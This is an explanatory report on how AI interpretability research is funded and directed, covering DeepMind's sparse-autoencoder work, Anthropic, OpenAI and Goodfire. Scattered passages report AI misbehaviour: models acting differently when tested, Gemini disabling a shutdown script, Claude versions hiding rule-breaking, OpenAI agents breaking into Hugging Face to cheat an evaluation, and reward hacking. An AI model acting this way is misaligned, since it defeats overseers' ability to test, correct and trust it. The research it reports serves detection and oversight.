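Shah and Farquhar don't say when the interpretability team was founded or how many people are on it. Its members were already studying sparse autoencoders in the first half of 2024. The team's first large release, that August, had ten authors, including Shah and another of ASAT's leaders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team's statement of strategy, had eight, so its core is probably about that size.

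In August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis announced the change in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Been Kim also works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, separately from Nanda's team. Kim's best-known method, from 2018, measures how strongly a human-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects an image classifier's output. Kim and colleagues later extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. Their research focuses more on communication between people and machines than on catastrophic risk. The two approaches have since moved closer together. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, lists Kim and Nanda under the same heading, and Nanda's team has thanked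 Kim as one of the people who reached some of its current views first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that the DeepMind team uses.

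Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers that the model computes at one token position. The autoencoder processes it in three steps.

1. **Encode.** It multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives z = W_enc x + b_enc. The new list has M numbers, one for each feature, and M is much larger than n. In Gemma Scope it ranges from about 16,000 to about a million.
2. **Keep few features active.** Each feature has its own threshold θ, which training sets. If the feature's number is above the threshold it stays as it is, and otherwise it becomes zero. The result is f(x) = σ(z), where σ is this rule, called JumpReLU.
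3. **Reconstruct.** It computes x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant.

Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, ‖f(x)‖₀, multiplied by a penalty, λ. Activating another feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Raising λ therefore produces descriptions of an activation that use fewer features but are less accurate.

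If the encoder produces 0.2, 4.0, 0.1 and 3.0 for four features whose thresholds are all 0.5, only the second and fourth features stay active. The reconstruction is then four times the second direction plus three times the fourth, plus the constant, and the penalty is 2λ.

The loss has no term for whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hope that rarely active features will represent recognisable concepts, and they check by looking at the texts that activate each one. Lieberum and colleagues tested the reconstruction by replacing x with x̂ while the language model was running and measuring how much worse its predictions became. They also warned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

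### Gemma Scope

A small sparse autoencoder is easy to train, but following a computation through a whole model requires one for every layer. In August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. The set covers every layer of two of the models and three layers of a larger one. The team trained autoencoders at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the running total that the layers add to. The work took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model of 2020.

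Storage was another obstacle. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes, because recomputing them for each training run would have cost far more. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, close to what cloud companies charge for ordinary storage, this would cost about $450,000 a month, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's grant to Wattenberg and Viégas at Harvard provided in a year ($500,000). At the same price, storing the activations for one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $2,200 a month. A university group could afford to train one autoencoder but not the whole set. Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce the cost. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, proposes training autoencoders for groups of layers.

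Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025, for the newer Gemma 3 family. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list the release's contents by type but give no total. The five models have 188 layers between them, and each layer has autoencoders at three places, in two sizes and two levels of sparsity, which makes 2,256 autoencoders. A second version of each, adjusted for the models' chat versions, brings the total to about 4,500.

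| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in full | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Sparse autoencoders | More than 400, or over 2,000 counting different sparsity levels | About 4,500 counting different sparsity levels and chat versions |
| Data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
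| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |
| Chat models | Three layers of one model | All five models |

The storage and parameter figures for the second release come from DeepMind's announcement, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy.

The second release also contains transcoders. An autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates a step in the computation. It takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a few active features. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another becomes linear, which makes circuits much easier to trace. McDougall and colleagues also trained versions that span several layers, because a model may spread one feature across them. The resources needed to train the fullest kind grow with the square of the number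 of layers, and they trained it only for the two smallest models.

Google released both sets under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and the website Neuronpedia lets people browse the features without writing code. Later research has used them, including *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2. The releases also help Google promote its models. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a post for software developers, Google presented Gemma Scope alongside new Gemma 2 models as evidence of its commitment to responsible AI.

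### Where sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods

By the time of the second release, the team had stopped treating sparse autoencoders as a research priority. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell what this meant for the tool's usefulness, although a perfect reconstruction would have been a great success. Nanda admitted that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

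The team then tested autoencoders on practical tasks against methods that need less compute. In March 2025 it published its findings as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* and announced that it was moving away from autoencoder research.

One task was to classify text. The usual method is a linear probe, which is trained directly on the model's activations. The team expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to work better on text unlike its training data, because it would rely on meaningful concepts instead of accidental patterns. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were also poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. A study by other researchers found that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but they did worse than the alternative when the text was all in English.

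Anthropic also compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's pre-release tests of the model found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team took the model's activations on prompts about being tested and subtracted its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, which gave them a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the activations while the model ran, a method called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method, although the field had hoped they would find clean directions for abstract concepts.

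The 8% figure calls for some caution because the direction might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains the result. This problem matters less for the comparison between methods.

On the tasks where autoencoders lost, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a steering direction. The team still considers autoencoders a powerful tool when nobody knows what to look for. They have helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing, and uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The negative results are persuasive partly because the team had worked on the method for a year and had good reason to want it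 to work. They justify putting fewer resources into autoencoders, but they don't show that Gemma Scope was useless. The team released a successor to Gemma Scope after seeing these results, and McDougall and colleagues explain that the quality of other people's research with the first release had encouraged them.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025 the team announced that it had given up its ambitious attempt to reverse engineer whole networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project should now begin with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, such as stopping a model from recognising when it is being tested. The researchers choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy for the problem and try the simplest methods first. They aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

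They gave two main reasons. The first is that AI models have improved, so behaviour that safety researchers could once only imagine, such as acting differently when tested, now occurs in real systems and can be studied there. The second is that interpretability had produced useful results from very incomplete explanations, while near-complete ones still seemed far away. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think the field has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest.

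The team's study of shutdown resistance shows how far the new approach can depart from the old one, because it did not examine the model's internals at all. Researchers had given Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out, and found that it was trying to reconcile the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, an AI safety group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

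Nanda and colleagues accept that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense. They once required work to both use a model's internals and try to understand its behaviour, but now either is enough. Steering Sonnet counts because it uses internals, even though it explains little, and reading Gemini's reasoning counts because it explains behaviour. This broader scope makes it harder to tell whether Google is paying for mechanistic interpretability or for AI safety research by former mechanistic interpretability researchers.

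The change had begun before the announcement. *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied*, a notice for a new applied interpretability group, told candidates that they would try probes before sparse autoencoders, and that they would switch to a different problem if a method using the model's internals did not work better than changing its instructions. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described moving from work with a low chance of an enormous benefit to work with a high chance of a moderate one.

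### The case for understanding the whole model

One commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement objected that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who accept only projects with a clear route to impact may never find the most important ideas. The commenter called arguments for requiring such a route "quite EA-flavored" and suggested that effective altruism's growth might have steered a generation of safety researchers away from fundamental science. On this view, the movement has harmed the field through habits of reasoning that would persist even if its grants ended.

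The team concedes part of the argument. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, and they want some of the field to continue with it. But they think too many people do it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They think the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one. Another reply to the commenter was that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. A different critic thought the pivot was overdue. They had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and blamed its long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

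Another argument for complete explanations is practical. If researchers can account for 90% of what a model computes, a dangerous goal might still be hidden in the other 10%. Wiblin put this difficulty to Nanda, who answered that no method will provide certainty and that developers should combine several imperfect ones. The disagreement is partly about whether that will be enough. People who think a capable model could evade every partial check have more reason to pursue full understanding, even if success is unlikely. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both camps, argues that each is right about something important but misses something else.

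The strongest new evidence for the ambitious side appeared in autumn 2026. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original Circuits articles and is now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that the last layer of the image model studied in those articles looked incomprehensible mainly because of faults in its design, and that superposition was the wrong explanation. With ordinary changes to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons in MLP blocks are sparse, can be described concisely, and behave predictably.

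If these findings hold widely, researchers could study a network's own parts without first training an autoencoder to separate them, and the DeepMind team was too pessimistic about what is achievable. But the findings do not overturn the team's comparisons. Accurate descriptions of neurons would still have to help someone detect deception or correct a model better than a probe does. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

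Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons, which bears on DeepMind's preference for simple methods, is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may catch less than it did in 2025. Researchers would then have a practical need to study the model's internals again.

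### Work on Google's models in 2026

The DeepMind team has been preparing for that possibility. Its most detailed recent study concerns DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that people cannot read directly. The worry is that such a model could do a lot of reasoning where nobody can see it.

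*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measured opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through a state people can interpret. The upper bound for the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same base architecture was 21,235. For DiffusionGemma it was 608,016, 28.6 times as much, if the vectors count as unreadable and the model makes the maximum of 48 revisions. It usually needs 12 to 16. If the vectors count as readable, DiffusionGemma's bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

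To test whether the vectors are readable, they replaced each one with a version that carried information about only a few likely tokens. Keeping the eight most likely tokens, or every token with a probability above 3%, preserved the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the tokens kept on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% rule, most were the word the model eventually wrote at that position or nearby, or something similar in meaning. Keeping eight tokens produced many uninterpretable ones, because the model often already assigned most of the probability to its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary.

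DiffusionGemma is about as transparent as the ordinary model in the information it passes on, and monitors could learn about as much from its written reasoning. How it uses the information is harder to follow, since later words can influence earlier ones and any word can change at any step. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google designed and trained this model. Developers can still repeat the study's test before adopting a less transparent design. Outsiders could have done much of this work, but the team worked with the people at Google who build text diffusion models.

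The team also works directly on Gemini, Google's main commercial model. Shah and Farquhar report that the team worked on probes and helped to build them into the system that protects Gemini from misuse. A probe adds little computation to a deployed model because it uses activations the model has already computed. The team has built AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how their behaviour differs. Colleagues have used these agents to check whether their safety training had side effects. In a talk in December 2025, Nanda described reading transcripts that few people outside Google could have seen. They came from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

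These projects are part of a wider change in ASAT. It used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now expect current models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so they think improving Gemini's alignment may also help with those later systems.

### What Google would pay for anyway

The team's funding is clearly independent of effective altruism, but its people are less clearly so. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities wanted in applicants. ASAT's members accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Applicants whose careers do not show this concern should explain why they want to change direction. Many effective altruists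 would meet this requirement, but so would plenty of people outside the movement. In their strategy statement, Nanda and his seven co-authors say their priority is helping AGI go well and do not describe themselves as effective altruists. ASAT does recruit among the movement's readers. Somebody copied the applied group's notice onto the Effective Altruism Forum, with an introduction explaining that the poster had too few points there to share it in the usual way, which suggests that at least this recruiter was not a regular contributor.

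The team publishes both on forums and in academic venues. It announces plans and informal results on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where the argument about its change of strategy also took place. It published Gemma Scope in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop for language researchers. Nanda and another member, Arthur Conmy, joined Sharkey and others in writing the review of open problems that appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Nanda also helps to organise academic workshops. If the forums closed, the team would lose a quick way to reach people who share its aims, but it could still publish its research.

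Effective altruism's clearest influence on the team is in its choice of questions. Nanda and colleagues recommend their approach as the most "neglected and tractable" part of interpretability, given that AGI may arrive soon. Effective altruists use the same two criteria, along with importance, to choose between causes. The team first asks which problem matters most for the long-term outcome and where its skills would add most, and only then what would be interesting to study. People can reason this way without belonging to the movement, and the team also credits academics such as Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Potts with influencing its views. Even so, a team created only to improve Google's products would probably have chosen different problems.

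Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and say the company gives them a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't fully check this, but some evidence supports it. People outside Google had argued for similar changes earlier, and the team published its failures at length. Whatever the motive, the change made the team more valuable to Google. A probe that catches misuse protects the company from scandal and legal trouble, and an explanation of why Gemini disabled a script helps engineers fix the product. Google would have reason to pay for both even if none of its managers worried about human extinction.

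Google has weaker commercial reasons to pay for some of the other work. Gemma Scope 2 brings it publicity and may attract researchers to its open-weight models, but a company thinking only of sales could have released something much smaller. ASAT has also advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years, which mostly benefits the field. Research on detecting deceptive models that do not yet exist is even harder to justify in this year's budget. Farquhar and Shah think it plausible that much of ASAT's work would not have happened anywhere else. They are recruiting, so they have a reason to say so, but most of the work they mention is of this less commercial kind.

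They also report significant support from the company's leadership, but they wrote in July, a month before Hassabis stepped back. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a statement about the change that makes delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" the primary focus. Shah had told Wiblin in December 2025 that the harder part of safety work was doing it amid the competing demands of a frontier company. If those demands grow, the team's free tools and long-range research are likely to be most at risk of cuts, and its production probes least. Effective-altruist funders could pay for some outside research to replace what was lost, but they could not give the researchers access to Gemini's internals.

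## Other companies and private investors

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all fund their own interpretability teams, and since 2024 venture capital firms have backed startups that sell interpretability tools. One of them, Goodfire, has raised $207 million, about 60 times the $3.5 million in effective-altruist research grants already described. Commercial funding appears to be the strongest evidence that the field is independent of effective altruism, though Anthropic's spending is less clear evidence because some of its early investors and senior staff came from the movement.

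### Why Anthropic studies its own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked on interpretability since its founders left OpenAI. Chris Olah is one of the seven co-founders, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives Olah's title in November 2026 as interpretability research lead. Author lists roughly indicate the team's size. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of the computations behind Claude's answers, has 27 authors, while the DeepMind team's strategy statement has eight.

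In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons for pursuing this research. He wrote that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that developers can't find out by questioning the model, because a deceptive model would give false answers. He added that developers find the tricks that get past a model's safeguards one at a time, by trial and error, but might block them systematically if they could see what dangerous knowledge the model holds.

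Companies also have commercial reasons to pursue interpretability. Lenders can't use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation, and biologists learn little from a model that predicts protein data if they can't understand how it does so. Amodei told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that they should invest more in it themselves if they disliked the idea. Because the research serves both safety and profit, the team's existence is weak evidence of which the company would put first if the two conflicted.

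Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, though a full "MRI for AI" might take five to ten years. At the time, Anthropic's team had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The team's recent turn towards work that helps within 6 to 18 months suggests that it isn't waiting until it understands models fully.

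The company has also tried Olah's auditing game on a language model. Groups looked for a planted fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and more than one group found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

By 2026 Anthropic was using these tools on models it meant to deploy. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April, describes rare episodes in which early versions broke a rule and then concealed it. Researchers examined the model's activations during these episodes and found active features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. Amodei had hoped for this kind of evidence, but it depends on the researchers having labelled the features correctly, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have Claude's weights.

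### Investors and staff from the movement

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. His Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports AI safety research. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was another early investor. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

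Some of the personal links are as close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic also has a trust that can appoint directors and whose members hold no shares in the company. One of its first members was Zach Robinson, who at the time ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations. Pollard retells Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan's story of a car journey with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good.

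None of this makes Anthropic an effective-altruist organisation. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amazon and Google later invested far more than the movement's donors had. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, disagrees, arguing that the listing has enriched many employees who are effective altruists, openly or secretly, or are at least curious about the movement. Shultz may be right about some of them, but the claim is very hard to disprove because it includes people who hide their beliefs.

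### Where Anthropic's new wealth may go

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Charities could receive some of this wealth in three ways. The figures below come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which drew on estimates by TechCrunch and the Associated Press.

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | When the money could move |
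|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion | About $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | $83 | Within a year of the listing, some after about six months |

Anthropic owns all of the Public Benefit Fund, a company to which it has given 5% of its shares. About half the staff take part in the employee scheme. For each share they pledge, Anthropic gives three if they joined early enough and one if they are newer. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which the donor recommends gifts to charities. The law sets no deadline for these accounts to pay anything out.

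The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is the largest sum and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not finalized the recipients. The pledges' value also depends on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated the lower figure of nearly $80 billion from a private share price less than a month before the listing.

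Pollard reports predictions that nonprofits connected to effective altruism will see some of the largest increases in funding from this, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for them. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, though he didn't expect it to dominate. The same month, it raised its commitment to GiveWell for global health to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for such work in future. Donors who share the movement's reasoning could decide that their money is needed more for malaria or farm animals than for interpretability, especially since their employer already funds interpretability.

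Anthropic's gifts so far don't closely follow effective altruism's priorities. It has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, with early grants going to a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will also give to a government savings scheme for children.

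Interpretability could still gain a lot from a tiny share of the $23 billion that employees themselves have pledged. A thousandth would be $23 million, more than all the cash gifts MATS lists for 2025. Such a gift would be hard to classify. If a member of Olah's team gave Anthropic shares to MATS through Coefficient, the money would come from both industry and effective altruism. It might also compromise the recipients' independence, since they could be studying the faults of models made by the company whose shares paid for their work.

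### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, where Olah's group wrote the Circuits articles, has continued to publish interpretability research without that group. In 2023 it used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and to score how well each explanation predicted the neuron's behaviour. The next year it trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It released the code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, but not GPT-4's weights.

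Two OpenAI projects from 2025 had more to do with safety. In the first, researchers asked why a model that learns one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave more generally. They found a feature associated with unpleasant characters in the training text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving model behave better. In the second, researchers tried to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. They forced nearly all the weights of small transformers to zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. This let them trace whole circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models need much more computation to reach a given level of ability, so they are unlikely to replace commercial models soon.

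In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. The crisis gave OpenAI a more urgent reason to look inside its models. As staff tried to understand this and other breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The acquisition price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that the field gave up on neurons too early.

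Goodfire turned the offer down, according to reporting relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but they will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it would be weak as independent scrutiny but good evidence that a leading AI company wants the service.

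In October 2025, Meta researchers described a way to check a model's reasoning by examining its internal computation. They replaced the MLP blocks of a Llama model with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of its reasoning. They then trained a classifier to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of mistaken ones. Meta may have helped the field more by letting people download Llama's weights. Goodfire's first product, Ember, for example, gave customers access to the internals of Llama 3.3 70B.

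### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho and Balsam, the business leaders, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting software startup. McGrath, the scientific leader, came from DeepMind, where, according to Goodfire, he had founded the mechanistic interpretability team. He had also worked on a study in which grandmasters learned chess ideas from AlphaZero.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
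|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Work-Bench |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's last funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Its main product is now Silico, an AI agent for interpretability research. A customer gives Silico a research goal, and it plans the experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that people can inspect. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis among Silico's methods. Goodfire sells versions of Silico for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and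 vision.

Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation whose DNA model Goodfire has studied. Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds AI models of biology, examined a model trained on chemical marks on DNA and identified a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease. Hospitals and biology companies can want such results without having any view on whether AI threatens humanity.

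Another project is closer to the movement's concerns. Goodfire trained a language model using rewards from a probe that reads the model's internal signals, and reports that the model then invented facts half as often. This resembles the third benefit in Hubinger's 2019 list, which was based on Olah's views, and it carries the risk that Hubinger noted there. If the model learned to satisfy the probe while still inventing facts, developers would lose one of their ways of detecting the problem.

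Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes only to monitor models for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating rather than by doing the task. The researchers found a clear signal of reward hacking in the activations and trained probes to detect that signal while a model is running. One of the 18 authors is Atticus Geiger, whose research group had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Grants can therefore help support researchers whose later work benefits a company, a contribution that would not appear in a list of Goodfire's investors.

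### Which investors want a return

Most of Goodfire's backers are ordinary venture capital firms, which have to earn money for their own investors. Work-Bench says in *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* that it invested partly because it had long known Ho, whom it had backed at RippleMatch. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures spoke of helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. In the same announcement, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making networks understandable and a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

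Juniper Ventures has the clearest safety motive, since it was set up to invest in companies that make AI safer. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists it as an existing investor in Goodfire by the Series B. Eric Schmidt, a new investor in that round, also funds interpretability through Schmidt Sciences. Anthropic's motives are mixed, because it stands to gain from better tools as well as from a return on its investment. Menlo's position is also complicated, because it was already a large investor in Anthropic.

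The largest funders appear to want returns, which is good evidence that interpretability can attract capital without appealing to the beliefs of effective altruism. It is weaker evidence of a market, because Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation reflects what investors hope the company will earn rather than what it sells now. If customers turn out to prefer simpler methods, as the DeepMind team did for several tasks, the investors could leave faster than a foundation would.

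### Guide Labs, Martian and Transluce

Guide Labs builds language models that are interpretable by design, so that no one has to reverse engineer them. Its co-founder Julius Adebayo came to the subject through academic research on explanation, with little influence from the Alignment Forum. He was the lead author of a 2018 study that helped turn researchers against saliency maps. The company raised about $9 million from investors led by Initialized Capital. In February 2026 it released the weights of Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computations through a layer of concepts people can read and adjust.

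Martian sells a router, software that predicts which language model will answer a request best and sends the request there. Its founders hope that understanding models' internals will improve those predictions, but a router only needs to predict how well a model will do, so Martian could probably sell a good one without explaining why a model does well. The company is also a small funder of interpretability research and has offered $1 million in prizes for it.

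Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded in 2024. It began with tools that use AI to describe neurons and now also investigates how AI agents behave. Like Goodfire, it is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. The team will use transcripts and models' written reasoning to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults, so the project is closer to evaluation than to mechanistic interpretability. Donors therefore have to pay Transluce's staff, and some useful work of this kind will probably always need philanthropy.

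### What companies keep to themselves

Companies can pay higher salaries than universities can, and they can fund the engineering needed to study very large models. Goodfire, for example, has built a system for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can also examine models before release and compare versions from different stages of training. Outside researchers can't get this access with grant money.

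Company-backed research often involves secrecy. Companies decide which results to publish, and they have reasons to hold back a method that gives them an advantage or a finding that embarrasses them. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with Altman's earlier promise of "employee level" access.

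Goodfire also relies on models and data that others release for free. In one project, it traced unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples. It could do this because Ai2, a nonprofit institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its training data and methods as well as its models' weights. If every developer kept its models closed, startups would have fewer models to test their tools on, and university researchers could not check the results.

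### Whether a market proves independence

This part of the field does not depend financially on effective-altruist grants. If those grants stopped, Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire would keep paying their interpretability researchers. Hospitals would still want to know what a biological model has learned, and OpenAI would still need to find out why its agents broke into other people's computers.

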